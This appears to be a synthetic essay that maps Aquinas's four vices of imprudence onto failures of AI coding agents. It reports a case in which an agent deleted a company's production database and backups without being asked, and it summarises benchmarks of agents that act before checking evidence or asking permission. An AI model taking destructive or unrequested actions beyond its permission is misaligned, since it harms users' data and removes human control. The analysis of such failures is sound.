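# Aquinas's Four Vices of Imprudence as a Classification of AI Agent Failures

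## Prudence in Aquinas and how a language-model agent works

Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274), a Dominican friar and theologian, wrote the *Summa Theologiae* as a textbook for theology students. The second half of its second part, cited as II-II, covers the virtues one at a time, together with the vices that oppose them. Questions 47 to 56 cover prudence, the virtue by which practical reason finds, judges and commands the right means to a good end. In questions 53 and 54, Aquinas divides imprudence into four vices: precipitation (rushing into action without deliberating), inconsideration (judging badly by neglecting what the judgment depends on), inconstancy (withdrawing from a good purpose) and negligence (lacking the alertness to carry out what one should). An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it acts, reads the result and acts again. People already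 describe agents' failures as hasty or careless, and Aquinas's four vices offer more exact terms for them, though whether a machine can have a vice is a separate dispute.

A failure that Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates to 24 April 2026 shows why the choice of word matters. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it unasked. It used an access token that someone had created for a limited function but that carried broad permissions at Railway, the company's cloud host. With one request,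 it deleted the storage volume that held the live database and its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage that followed at 30 hours.

PocketOS's engineers then asked the agent to explain what it had done. Its reply, which Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) prints at length, supports three diagnoses. The agent had not read Railway's documentation on how volumes work across environments, which looks like haste. It had assumed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments used the volume, which looks like poor judgment. And it had standing rules against guessing and against destructive operations that the user had not requested, so perhaps it had dropped a plan it was supposed to keep. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*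 quotes Crane as saying that the rules in the reply matched Cursor's documented system prompt and his project's own rules. But the rule against destruction, as the agent quoted it, names git commands, which operate on the version history of code, and the deletion was not a git command. The agent may have broken the rule, or the rule may not have covered this case.

The three diagnoses call for different repairs. If the trouble was haste, the developer can require the agent to look up the documentation before any irreversible request. That won't help much if the agent reads the right page and still misjudges which volume it is working with. If it dropped a rule, more information won't help, because it already had what it needed. A fourth explanation puts the cause outside the agent's reasoning. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, traces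 the start of the failure to the agent's production-level access.

### Prudence and its three acts

In New Advent's *Question 47. Prudence, considered in itself*, which follows the 1920 English translation, Aquinas takes from Aristotle the definition of prudence as "right reason applied to action". He holds that natural reason supplies the ends of the moral virtues and prudence finds the means. Prudence is needed only where there is no fixed way of reaching the end. A doctor or a navigator has to deliberate because the means are uncertain, while someone building a syllogism can follow set rules. Since every action is a particular action, the prudent person has to know both the general principle and the particular facts it applies to. For example, someone who knows that one should not destroy live data also needs to know that a particular volume holds live data.

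Article 8 of the question divides the work into three acts. Counsel is inquiry into what one could do. Judgment settles which of the discovered means is right. Command applies to action what one has counselled and judged. *A Companion to the Summa, Volume III*, a commentary by the Dominican Farrell, gives the example of someone who wants an evening at the theatre. He scans the list of plays in town (counsel), picks the best one (judgment), then gets the tickets and goes (command). If he stops after counsel, he has some information but doesn't see a play, and if he stops after judgment, he has something to argue about but still doesn't see one.

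The example more or less contains Aquinas's reason for calling command the chief act of prudence. Prudence is reason applied to action, so its chief act must be the act of reason closest to action, which is command. He supports this by comparing prudence with art, meaning any skill of making things. A craftsman who spoils a piece on purpose is a better craftsman than one who spoils it by mistake, since the first at least judged correctly. But a person who knowingly does the wrong thing is more imprudent than one who does it by mistake, because the knowing wrongdoer fails in command. If correct judgment were the chief act of prudence, as it is of art, the knowing wrongdoer would be the less imprudent of the two.

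One of the objections that Aquinas answers is that commanding belongs to the will, because the will is what moves us. He replies that simply to move does belong to the will, but that command is motion together with a kind of ordering, and ordering is the work of reason. The word also covers what a person directs himself to do, so nobody needs subordinates in order to command in this sense. (It has nothing to do with the commands that a programmer types into a computer.)

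The classification also depends on the claim that the three acts can fail separately. If bad action always came from bad judgment, there would be one kind of imprudence with several names. Aquinas answers this objection in New Advent's *Question 51. The virtues which are connected with prudence* by noting that we sometimes judge rightly and then delay, or act negligently or in the wrong order. He adds that good counsel, good judgment and good command come from different causes, and that many people are good at counsel and poor at judgment. This is more an appeal to common human experience than a proof. Whether the three acts can fail separately in agents has to be tested, and the answer could differ from one system to another.

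Solicitude, the subject of article 9, belongs to command. Aquinas uses the word to mean alert readiness to do what one has judged right, rather than worry. He cites Isidore of Seville, who derived the Latin word from *solers* (shrewd) and *citus* (quick), and Aristotle's maxim that one should be slow in taking counsel and quick in carrying it out. An observer who only measures how long somebody took therefore cannot tell whether the slowness was a merit in taking counsel or a fault in carrying it out. Human affairs are never certain enough to make solicitude unnecessary, but a person can have too much of it, which Aquinas attributes to fear and distrust. According to Farrell, a man who spends three months on every angle of a problem, hoping for a guarantee, is less prudent than one who weighs the relevant possibilities and acts.

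### The parts of prudence and its companion virtues

Aquinas also lists eight things that an act of prudence needs to go well. In New Advent's *Question 48. The parts of prudence*, he calls them integral parts and compares them to the wall, roof and foundations of a house. The definitions in the table condense those in questions 48 and 49, with question 49 taken from the 1947 edition of *The Summa Theologica*. The last column follows Farrell, who illustrates the parts with Mary and Joseph planning their journey from Nazareth to Bethlehem.

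| Part | What it supplies | In Farrell's example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Experience of what happens in most cases | Earlier trips to Jerusalem, with their route and difficulties |
| Understanding | A right estimate of the particular matter in hand | The political situation, the caravan departures, Mary's condition |
| Docility | Readiness to learn from others | Advice from townspeople who knew the road |
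| Shrewdness | Quickness in finding the answer for oneself | Joseph's decision to use the stable |
| Reason | Moving from what one knows to a further conclusion | Putting all of this together into a plan |
| Foresight | Directing present means to a distant end | Ordering the preparations to the goal of Bethlehem |
| Circumspection | Comparing the means with the circumstances | Mountain cold, exposure at night, fatigue |
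| Caution | Avoiding obstacles and the evil mixed in with the good | Waiting to travel with a group |

The first five parts of prudence concern knowing, and the last three concern command. Foresight is the principal part, and solicitude falls under it. Circumspection is closely relevant to agents. Aquinas's example is that showing signs of love is a fitting way to win someone's affection, unless the other person is proud or suspects flattery. The means is good in itself, but the circumstances can make it unsuitable. Similarly, deleting a test volume that seems disposable is harmless unless it holds the company's bookings.

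A single part of prudence can serve several acts, so a missing part does not always identify the act that failed. Love (2019), in *Aquinas's ‘Integral Parts of Prudence’ as a Resource for Human Formation*, finds that counsel seems to call on all eight parts, while command relies particularly on foresight, circumspection and caution. Foresight is involved in every act. Aquinas remarks that right order to an end includes right counsel, judgment and command together.

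Counsel and judgment have virtues of their own, which assist prudence. *Eubulia* is the disposition to deliberate well, which includes finding suitable means and deliberating at the right speed, and excludes clever planning for an evil end. *Synesis* is good judgment in ordinary cases that the common rules cover. *Gnome* is good judgment in cases they do not cover, and it relies on a higher principle. For example, one ought to return what somebody has left in one's keeping, but not to an enemy of one's country. The PocketOS rule about git commands calls for *gnome*, because a person or agent has to understand the rule's purpose to read it as a ban on deleting a storage volume.

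### The agent loop

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, a small piece at a time. It becomes an agent when other software, often called the harness, runs it repeatedly and connects its output to tools.

When a user types a task, the harness (Cursor, in the PocketOS case) adds standing instructions, the project's rules and a description of each tool. All of this goes into a single text, the context, which the model reads. The model has only this context and what it learned in training to work from. Because the context has a maximum length, the harness may cut or summarise older material during a long task, so a rule from the first message can be missing from what the model reads two hundred steps later.

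The model then writes a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names a tool and supplies details such as which file to open or where to send a request. Many agents first write some reasoning text about the situation and what they plan to try. The harness, rather than the model, carries out the call with whatever permissions the harness has, perhaps after asking a human to approve. There was no such check at PocketOS, and Railway's interface, according to Techzine, required no confirmation either. The harness then appends the result, which is the tool's output or error message, to the context and runs the model again on the longer text.

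The loop stops when the model writes a message with no tool call, which the harness treats as the final answer, even if the message falsely reports that the work is finished. The loop can also stop because the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or cost, or because a person interrupts.

Separating reasoning text from tool calls doesn't quite separate Aquinas's counsel and judgment from command, because some tool calls are part of counsel. Opening a page of documentation is part of an inquiry, for example, while deleting a volume carries out a decision, but the harness treats both as the same kind of event. Counsel may take forty calls or be missing entirely. The basic loop doesn't require inquiry before an irreversible action unless a developer adds that requirement. To tell which act failed, one has to look at what the agent was doing with a given step.

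### Trajectories and failure taxonomies

The evidence for such a reading is the trajectory, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results on one task. A full trajectory of the PocketOS run, for instance, would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before it deleted the volume.

A trajectory does not contain the computation inside the model that produced each piece of text. Reasoning text is the closest thing to a record of thought, but a model can write reasons that played little part in producing the action, and some developers show users only a summary of the reasoning text, or none of it. If the agent never mentioned an option, the trajectory does not show whether the agent passed over it or never thought of it. The trajectory also lacks facts about the agent's surroundings, such as how far a token's permissions reached, where the backups were, or what the user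 would have said if asked, unless a tool call happened to bring them in.

For the same reason, the agent's explanation after the event deserves some suspicion. The apparent confession is new text that the model produced from a context that by then included the engineers' questions, with no privileged access to the earlier steps. Engineers can check its claim that it had not read the documentation against the tool calls, but its claim that it "guessed" is an interpretation that an outside reader of the trajectory is about as well placed to make.

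A failure taxonomy is a set of named, defined classes into which people sort observed failures. Developers want one to count failures, compare agents, check whether a change reduced the kind of failure it targeted, and choose what to fix next. Taxonomies can classify the same failure in different ways. The PocketOS failure is data loss when classified by effect, but it might fall under token permissions or backup storage when classified by the component at fault. A taxonomy built on Aquinas would classify it by the act of reason that went wrong.

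Whichever way a classification divides failures, its classes have to be clear enough that different readers put the same trajectory in the same class. If one reader files the PocketOS case under haste and another under a dropped rule, a count of hasty failures depends on the readers as much as on the agents. The scheme also needs a way to handle failures that fit no class, since forcing every failure into one of four classes will make it seem complete whether or not it is. Another difficulty is that several errors often occur in one run. In the PocketOS case, the agent might never have formed its wrong belief about the volume if it had read the documentation, and the belief would probably have done no harm if the agent had asked Crane first. The label could reasonably go to either the first error or the last one that somebody could have stopped. This problem is common when failures are sorted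 by acts of reason, because a judgment made after skipping inquiry will often be a bad judgment as well.

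## How Aquinas derives four vices from three acts of reason

In question 53, Aquinas counts four kinds of imprudence. A prudent act needs eight things, the integral parts of prudence, so an act can fall short in at least eight ways. Prudence also involves three acts of reason, which might suggest three vices. His argument for four is in article 2, where he asks whether imprudence is a special sin, meaning one with its own subject matter, or a general name for acting badly.

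Aquinas starts with objections to his own view. Whoever sins acts against right reason, and prudence is right reason about action, so imprudence seems to be present in every sin. Ignorance is already counted as a general cause of sin, and prudence is closer to moral action than knowledge is, so imprudence should be even more of a general cause. Another objection draws on Dionysius, an early Christian writer whom medieval theologians treated as a great authority, who held that any single defect is enough to produce evil. If so, the lack of each integral part of prudence would make its own kind of imprudence, and imprudence would not be a single vice.

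Aquinas replies that a sin can be general in more than one sense. Not every sin is a sin of imprudence, because imprudence has its own subject matter, the acts of reason. A burglar's sin, for instance, is theft. But every sin shares in imprudence, since nobody sins without some defect in the reason that directs the act. Imprudence is also a genus with the four vices as its species, just as "animal" is a genus that includes oxen and lions.

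This makes the vices difficult to use as a classification. If some defect of reason accompanies every wrong act, a determined reader can find one of the four vices in any wrong act and learn very little by doing so. The names are informative only when the defect of reason is the main thing wrong with the act.

In his reply about ignorance, Aquinas says that ignorance is not a moral fault in itself and becomes one only because of the negligence that came before it or the effect that follows, while imprudence is a moral fault by its nature. (The 1920 translation on New Advent has "mortal sin" here, but the Latin is *peccati moralis*, "moral sin", so the point is whether ignorance is a moral fault at all, not how grave it is.) Someone who lacked a fact and had no way of getting it is therefore ignorant but not imprudent. To call a mistake imprudent, one has to know what the person could have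 found out.

### Three ways of dividing imprudence

Aquinas gives three ways to divide imprudence into species, and each follows one of the ways in which he divides prudence.

One way Aquinas divides imprudence, which he mentions only briefly, is by whom the person governs. Guiding oneself takes a different kind of prudence from running a household, an army or a kingdom, and each kind has its own imprudence. This division is independent of the four vices, since a general can skip deliberation as easily as a private person can.

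Aquinas also divides imprudence by the acts of reason, and this division yields the four vices. Precipitation is a defect of counsel, the act that *eubulia* (good deliberation) perfects. Inconsideration is a defect of judgment, which *synesis* perfects in ordinary cases and *gnome* in exceptional ones. Inconstancy and negligence are defects of command, the proper act of prudence.

The virtues and vices don't match one to one. Counsel has one virtue and one vice, judgment has two virtues and one vice, and command has one virtue and two vices. So someone who misapplies a common rule has the same vice as someone who fails to see that a case falls outside the common rules, though they lack different virtues. If the PocketOS agent missed the purpose of its rule about git commands, it lacked *gnome*, but its vice would still be inconsideration.

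The remaining division goes by the integral parts of prudence. It could produce eight vices, and to avoid this Aquinas needs a principle for deciding when several defects make one kind of sin. He takes it from theft. If a man takes what isn't his, in the wrong place and at the wrong time, all from the same motive, he commits one kind of sin even though two circumstances are wrong. If he takes it from a sacred place in order to wrong that place, the motive makes it sacrilege, while taking it at the wrong time merely out of desire for possessions is simple avarice. Similarly, he says, missing parts of prudence make different species of sin only insofar as they concern different acts of reason.

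The comparison is not quite exact, because the theft cases differ by motive and the vices of imprudence differ by which act of reason fails. An impatient person might skip deliberation and then judge carelessly out of the same impatience, and the theft principle alone would seem to make that one kind of sin. To get two, Aquinas needs his separate claim that counsel, judgment and command are distinct acts that can fail independently, so the number of vices depends much more on that claim than on the analogy.

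### The reduction of eight missing parts

All eight integral parts serve the three acts of reason, so Aquinas concludes that the eight corresponding defects reduce to the four vices. Lack of caution and lack of circumspection come under inconsideration. Lack of docility, memory or reason belongs to precipitation. Lack of foresight, understanding or shrewdness belongs to negligence and inconstancy. He doesn't say which of these last three defects goes with which vice.

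Aquinas gives no reasons for the individual assignments in article 2, but he gives reasons for most of them in question 49. Counsel is an inquiry that moves from some things to others, which is the work of reason. He also writes that good counsel about the future requires memory of the past, because we argue from what has happened to what will happen. Docility is necessary because practical matters vary endlessly and no one person can consider them all. It makes sense that someone without reason, memory and docility would deliberate badly or not at all.

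Aquinas also plausibly assigns failures of circumspection and caution to inconsideration. Circumspection is attention to the few actual circumstances, out of infinitely many possible ones, that change reason's judgment about what to do. Caution is necessary because evil often looks like good, and telling them apart seems like a task for judgment.

Solicitude falls under foresight and negligence is a lack of solicitude, so it's reasonable to put lack of foresight under negligence. Isidore's etymology connects shrewdness with solicitude, and Aquinas uses it in question 49 to show that shrewdness belongs to prudence. Understanding is the hardest to explain. In question 49 it is a right estimate of some particular end, so perhaps a person who no longer sees why an end was good will drop the plan that served it. That would connect lack of understanding with inconstancy, though Aquinas does not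 make the argument.

### The conflict between articles 2 and 3

In article 3, Aquinas describes counsel as a staircase from reason down to bodily action. The steps are memory of the past, understanding of the present, shrewdness about future outcomes, reasoning that compares one thing with another, and docility towards the opinions of others. A person who skips these steps and acts on an impulse of will or passion is guilty of precipitation. But in article 2, Aquinas assigned lack of understanding and shrewdness to the vices of command.

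The table compares the two articles with question 48, where Aquinas sorts the parts into those that concern knowing and those that concern commanding.

| Part | Group in question 48 | Vice when it is missing, article 2 | A step of counsel in article 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Knowing | Precipitation | Yes |
| Understanding | Knowing | Negligence and inconstancy | Yes |
| Docility | Knowing | Precipitation | Yes |
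| Shrewdness | Knowing | Negligence and inconstancy | Yes |
| Reason | Knowing | Precipitation | Yes |
| Foresight | Commanding | Negligence and inconstancy | No |
| Circumspection | Commanding | Inconsideration | No |
| Caution | Commanding | Inconsideration | No |

The five steps of counsel in article 3 are the same five parts that question 48 assigns to knowing. Article 2 departs from this grouping by moving understanding and shrewdness from knowing to command, and circumspection and caution from command to judgment.

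Modern accounts tend to repeat the material without noting the discrepancy. Love lists the assignments of article 2 and, a few lines later, the five steps of article 3, without commenting on the difference. His version of article 2 is also inexact. He makes "improvidence" a vice of its own, opposed to understanding, and leaves only shrewdness for inconstancy and negligence, whereas for Aquinas improvidence is simply the lack of foresight. *Treatise on Prudence*, a set of course notes on a University of Notre Dame website, gives the assignments of article 2 correctly. But its notes on question 48 connect understanding and shrewdness with inquiry, while its notes on imprudence put the lack of them under bad command. Neither work reconciles the two placings, so any solution has to be reconstructed from Aquinas's own text.

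The words may shift in meaning. Understanding is a right estimate of a particular end in question 49, but a grasp of the present in article 3. Shrewdness is quickness in finding an answer for oneself in question 49, but in article 3 it concerns future outcomes, which one would have expected foresight to cover. Shrewdness may appear there because Aquinas needs something for each of past, present and future. On this reading, the two articles concern different defects with the same name.

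Alternatively, Aquinas may never have meant each part to serve only one act. Question 49 supports this well for shrewdness. Aquinas cites Isidore to connect it with solicitude. He then grants that deliberation should be slow and that shrewdness is quick, but answers that a good conjecture is still useful in counsel, and sometimes necessary when something has to be done without warning. So shrewdness has a role in both counsel and command, and a lack of it could show up in either. The same is probably true of understanding, since he holds that the whole process of prudence starts from it. If this is right, article 2 places each defect where it usually belongs, and article 3 lists what counsel needs.

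This second reading seems better because it doesn't require Aquinas to have changed his vocabulary between neighbouring articles. But if a missing part can spoil several acts, we can't identify the vice just from knowing which part was missing. For example, the PocketOS agent falsely believed that the volume it deleted belonged only to the test environment. As a failure to grasp the present situation, this belief is a lack of understanding, which Aquinas puts under precipitation in article 3 and under negligence or inconstancy in article 2. It is also a failure to compare the deletion with its circumstances, which he puts under inconsideration in article 2. The same mistake could therefore go under any of the four vices. Sorting failures by the act that failed, and using the missing parts only to describe how it failed, would be more consistent.

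### Why command has two vices

If each act of reason had exactly one corresponding vice, there would be only three vices. An objector in question 48 suggests that besides counselling, judging and commanding there is a fourth act, "use", which applies one's powers to carry out what reason commands, and that it might need a companion virtue too. In New Advent's text, Aquinas replies that right command and right use always go together, because the lower powers obey reason's command. So the fourth vice does not come from a fourth act. His reply also assumes that a right command gets carried out. That assumption is less safe for an AI agent, because a model can write a correct tool call that the surrounding software then fails to execute.

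Three acts yield four vices because command can fail in two ways, through inconstancy or negligence. Aquinas describes inconstancy as withdrawal from a definite good purpose, and adds that the inconstant person's reason fails to command what he has counselled and judged. A negligent person also fails to carry out a sound judgment, but he doesn't withdraw from his purpose. Suppose someone rightly decides to repay a debt on Friday. He is inconstant if, when Friday comes, he spends the money on something that has caught his fancy, and negligent if he never changes his mind but lets the day pass without paying. Love, summarising question 54, attributes negligence to the lack of a prompt will.

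Giving command more than one vice makes some sense. Counsel and judgment are finished once they reach a result, but command has to continue until the action is done, so it can fail to start or fail to last. Yet counsel can also fail in more than one way, and Aquinas gives it only one vice. He considers the objection that one can deliberate too slowly as well as too hastily, and answers that precipitation is more directly opposed to good counsel than excessive slowness, which at least resembles it. He also counts both rashness from impulse and rashness from contempt of a rule as precipitation. The three acts therefore don't require exactly four vices, since by the same standards he could have had one vice of command or two of counsel.

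### Where the list came from

The order of the text suggests another reason why there are four vices. In the prologue to question 53, Aquinas announces two topics, imprudence and negligence. He treats negligence separately because it opposes solicitude, which belongs to prudence. He discusses precipitation, inconsideration and inconstancy in articles 3 to 5. In article 6, before he has discussed negligence, he asks whether "the aforesaid vices" arise from lust, and cites the *Moralia*, Pope Gregory the Great's commentary on the Book of Job, for the view that they do. So Gregory had already grouped three of the vices together, and Aquinas added negligence because of its connection to solicitude. Perhaps two of the four ended up under command because each fitted best there.

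Aquinas relies on book VI of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* for the framework of acts and virtues. Aristotle treats good counsel, *synesis* and *gnome* as belonging to prudence, and Aquinas uses his maxim about slow deliberation to explain why haste is the typical fault of counsel. Gregory describes the gift of counsel, one of the gifts of the Holy Spirit, as a remedy for precipitation. This gave Aquinas authority for opposing precipitation to counsel, and he could fit the other vices into Aristotle's account in a similar way.

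In New Advent's text of question 48, Aquinas assembles the integral parts from several lists. Six come from Macrobius, a late Roman writer following the philosopher Plotinus. Aquinas adds memory from Cicero and shrewdness from Aristotle. Cicero's list had only memory, understanding and foresight. According to Aquinas, its foresight included caution and circumspection, and its understanding included reasoning, docility and shrewdness. That grouping is close to question 48's division between commanding and knowing, but it doesn't match article 2 of question 53, which assigns caution and circumspection to judgment and foresight to command.

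Aquinas cites Isidore of Seville's etymologies of "solicitous" and "prudent". Isidore derives "prudent" from *porro videns*, one who sees from afar, and Aquinas cites this when discussing why foresight is a part of prudence. Even a correct etymology is poor evidence about how people fail to act well.

The reduction in article 2 therefore joins two lists that different writers drew up for different purposes, so an imperfect fit is unsurprising. The four vices still aren't arbitrary, because Aquinas argues for their connection to the acts of reason. Their connection to the eight parts is looser.

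### Vices that resemble prudence

The four vices belong to one of two groups that Aquinas sets against prudence. At the start of question 53 he quotes Augustine, who distinguished vices that are plainly contrary to a virtue, as temerity is to prudence, from vices that falsely resemble one, as craftiness resembles prudence. Questions 53 and 54 cover the first group, which comes from a lack of prudence or of something it requires. Question 55 covers the second, which comes from misusing what prudence requires.

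In Love's summary of the counterfeits of prudence, prudence of the flesh is treating bodily goods as the final end of life. Craftiness is devising sham means to a good or evil end. Guile is carrying out a crafty plan, mainly through words, and fraud is carrying one out only through deeds. Aquinas traces this group to covetousness. *Treatise on Prudence* defines cunning more narrowly, as deceptive reasoning in the service of a good end.

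A contractor who forges a safety certificate so that a building can open on time may have remembered how earlier inspections went, asked someone who knew the forms, foreseen the questions and acted without delay. He would then show none of the usual signs of haste, carelessness or neglect, because he used these abilities to commit fraud. By the argument of article 2, the reason that directed him must still be defective, since no sin occurs without such a defect. But calling him precipitate or negligent would not describe what he did wrong.

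Question 55 also covers excessive solicitude, which is worry about present needs or the future that unsettles the mind. It isn't one of the four vices, although one of them, negligence, is a lack of the same readiness to act.

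## Precipitation: acting before taking counsel

The Latin word *praecipitatio* means a headlong fall, and Aquinas bases his staircase image in article 3 of question 53 on that meaning. In New Advent's text, a body falls headlong when an impulse, its own or another's, brings it down from a height all at once. Someone who takes counsel walks down five steps in order (memory, understanding, shrewdness, reasoning and docility), while the precipitate person falls past them.

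A person who jumps from the top of a staircase may still land on their feet. Similarly, a precipitate action may happen to be right, and anyone who checks only the result will miss the fault. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI agents. In its example, an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge refunds the correct charge in the correct amount, and the request succeeds. But the agent had only looked up a different charge that happened to have the same values, so it never established that the charge it refunded was a duplicate.

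Article 3 describes a person who takes none of the steps. But Article 2 puts lack of memory, lack of docility and lack of reason each under precipitation, so missing a single step seems to be enough. Aquinas doesn't say how much inquiry each step requires. Presumably it depends on the stakes, so an agent might need a colleague's opinion before deleting a shared file but not before opening one.

The steps have rough counterparts in an agent's trajectory. Memory corresponds to using earlier results and standing rules that are still in the agent's context. Understanding of the present corresponds to making a read-only call to check the current state of whatever the agent is about to change. Docility corresponds to reading the documentation and asking the user. These three usually leave visible traces, so a reader of the trajectory can often prove that an agent consulted nobody. But an agent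 can foresee an outcome and compare options without writing anything down, so a reader can rarely prove that it made no comparison.

Aquinas gives precipitation two causes in reply to the objection that it is really rashness, which implies presumption and so belongs to pride, not imprudence. He says people act without reason's direction either from an impulse of will or passion, or from contempt for the rule that ought to direct them. Acting from contempt is rashness in the strict sense, and it seems to come from a pride that refuses to submit to another's ruling. Precipitation covers both causes, though mainly impulse. A driver who runs a red light because he is afraid of missing a flight acts from impulse, while one who runs it because he thinks only worse drivers need traffic lights is rash.

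It is hard to establish either contempt or impulse as the cause of an agent's failure. We can see that a rule was in the context and that the agent broke it, but the agent might have misread the rule or given it too little weight, rather than held it in contempt. Impulse is even harder to establish, because a trajectory contains only text, which sometimes mentions passions but isn't itself a passion.

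Aquinas thinks that haste is further from good counsel than slowness is, since reason has many things to consider. A person who deliberates for too long is still taking counsel, though too much of it, while a hasty person isn't taking counsel at all. This leaves open which fault does more harm. An agent that asks needless questions has a different problem from precipitation. Because slowness resembles counsel, it can be mistaken for it, which makes haste harder to measure.

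### Guessing instead of looking

For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 trajectories by hand, in which three models (Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1) each attempted ten tasks 30 times. The paper names four recurring patterns of failure, one of which, "premature action without grounding", is close to Aquinas's precipitation. In one task, the agent has to find a piece of information in a database with four tables, without being told which tables it needs. An agent that takes counsel looks up the schema, the list of tables and their columns, before writing its query, while a precipitate agent guesses the names.

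The pattern is plausible, but the study offers limited evidence for it. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, the company behind the benchmark, and developed the categories while reading instead of defining them beforehand. Only one person coded the trajectories, so we don't know whether a second reader would have categorized them the same way. All three models also ran in "non-thinking" mode, without the extended reasoning text that many newer agents write before they act, which may account for some of their haste.

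One of Roig's other tasks shows why acting before inquiring isn't always a fault. The agent has to create two blank files in a directory that doesn't exist yet, though the instructions don't mention this. It can check for the directory first, or it can try to create a file and make the directory after getting an error. An agent that tries first acts before it knows the situation, but the attempt takes little effort, does no harm and reveals that the directory is missing, so it is itself a way of inquiring. Guessing a column name in a read-only query is often similar, provided that a wrong guess produces an error rather than a plausible wrong answer. Precipitation is a more serious fault when the action is hard to undo or when nothing would reveal the mistake.

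### Acting without the evidence

Lin and colleagues measured early action more strictly. They wrote 656 test cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. When a case requires the agent to act, a program checks whether the agent first obtained the required facts about the right person or item. They tested five models, each in two harnesses.

In 131 of the cases, the correct outcome is a single action. Depending on the model and harness, agents acted before completing the required checks in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs in which they attempted an action. When they completed the checks first, they succeeded 93.2% to 100% of the time in nine of the ten set-ups and 83.3% of the time in the other.

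These figures give some support to Aquinas's claim that the acts of reason can fail separately. Agents that were often poor at counsel were usually good at carrying out an action once they had the evidence for it. The comparison is imperfect because the cases in which agents completed their checks may have been easier. The result also depends on the researchers' view of which checks are necessary. To test that view, pairs of annotators reviewed 813 requirements and agreed about necessity on 93% of them before anyone resolved their differences.

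In a further experiment, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of the single-action cases, leaving the task and tools unchanged. They tested three set-ups, built on DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models. Removing the record made the agents 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, but they still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs without it.

Of the 66 runs in which an agent acted without the record, 65 included a call to the tool that should have supplied it, so the agents hadn't simply skipped the inquiry. The DeepSeek agent called that tool 2.57 times per case on average, up from 1.12 when the record was available. An agent that looks for a record, fails to find it and acts anyway has made the inquiry but drawn the wrong conclusion, which is closer to inconsideration than to precipitation. However, a call to the tool doesn't prove that the agent requested the missing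 record, or that it noticed the gap before it acted, so the runs probably contain both faults. The rate of acting before the checks were complete is therefore better evidence of precipitation than the more striking result of the withholding experiment.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether pressure makes agents act sooner, as it often does with people. When they added a general statement of urgency to the task, the DeepSeek agent acted in 18 of 43 cases, down from 23, and the GLM agent in 18, down from 20. The Qwen agent stayed at 23 of the 42 cases it completed under both conditions. Neither decrease is clearly different from chance, and no agent acted more often under pressure. The test could have missed a modest effect because it had so few cases, and a sentence about urgency is rather weak pressure. Still, the result does not support the idea that these agents act early because something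 like a passion hurries them.

Another variation had a larger effect. When the requester said that the missing record had already been checked and was satisfactory, the agents acted in only 6, 10 and 6 of the 43 cases. The reassurance may have made the agents more cautious by drawing attention to the missing record, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation. A general warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety, without naming the record, had no clear effect.

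### Asking less when acting

Sometimes an agent has all the facts but still needs permission to act. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests when agents ask for it. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one scenario, a user wants the generated files in a Downloads folder cleaned up, and the proposed action moves a thumbnail image to the Trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days. In a matching scenario, the proposed action permanently deletes the same thumbnail.

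There are 48 such matched pairs, twelve for each of four features: whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether the action can be undone, and whether other people will see the result. The pairs test whether a model's answer changes when the relevant feature changes. Three computer-science students labelled every scenario. They agreed only moderately on whether the model should act (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.54), so their majority answer serves more as a reference point than as the correct answer.

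Pochampally ran ten models from five families through every scenario five times. Agreement with the students was a poor guide to whether a model responds to what matters. A simple rule based on risky words and on phrases about missing information, written after the benchmark as a deliberate counterexample, agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models. But the rule changed its answer in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models responded in the intended direction in 46% to 71% of them.

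The models responded most strongly to whether the user had requested the action. When the request no longer covered it, every model chose to act less often, by at least 78 percentage points. Making an action irreversible reduced acting by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. The effects of stakes and reversibility are uncertain because 13 of the 24 pairs testing them also changed something else. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. Wording the question in five equivalent formats also changed how often a model chose to act, by as little as 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and as much as 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B.

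In a second setting, which bears most directly on precipitation, Pochampally gave the models 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out, with 15 simulated tools and up to three turns. The models could always ask the user a question, but every model asked less often than it had when judging the proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of its tool runs with a question to the user. Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 40.0% to 6.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 asked more often than any other model when it had tools, but did so in only 48 of 240 runs.

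In Aquinas's terms, the agent failed in command if it had already judged that it should ask permission and then went ahead without asking. If it never considered whether it needed permission while it was working, it failed in counsel, and its fault was precipitation.

One reason to call this a failure of command is that the model evidently can recognise that an action needs permission, since it often does so when asked. Its judgments are also related to its actions: every model tended to use the proposed tool more often in scenarios where it more often judged that it should act, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.75. If a man said that one should always ask before deleting a colleague's files, and later that day deleted some without asking, we would probably say that he judged correctly but didn't act on his judgment.

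A person who acts against his earlier judgment can remember making it. The model gave its judgments and carried out its tasks in separate runs, so an agent in the middle of a task had no earlier verdict in its context to abandon. The prompt in the judgment setting also supplied much of what the model would otherwise have had to work out through counsel. It named one specific action and listed asking for permission as one of four answers. In the tool setting, the agent had to come up with the action itself, and it had to think of asking for permission without any mention of it in the prompt.

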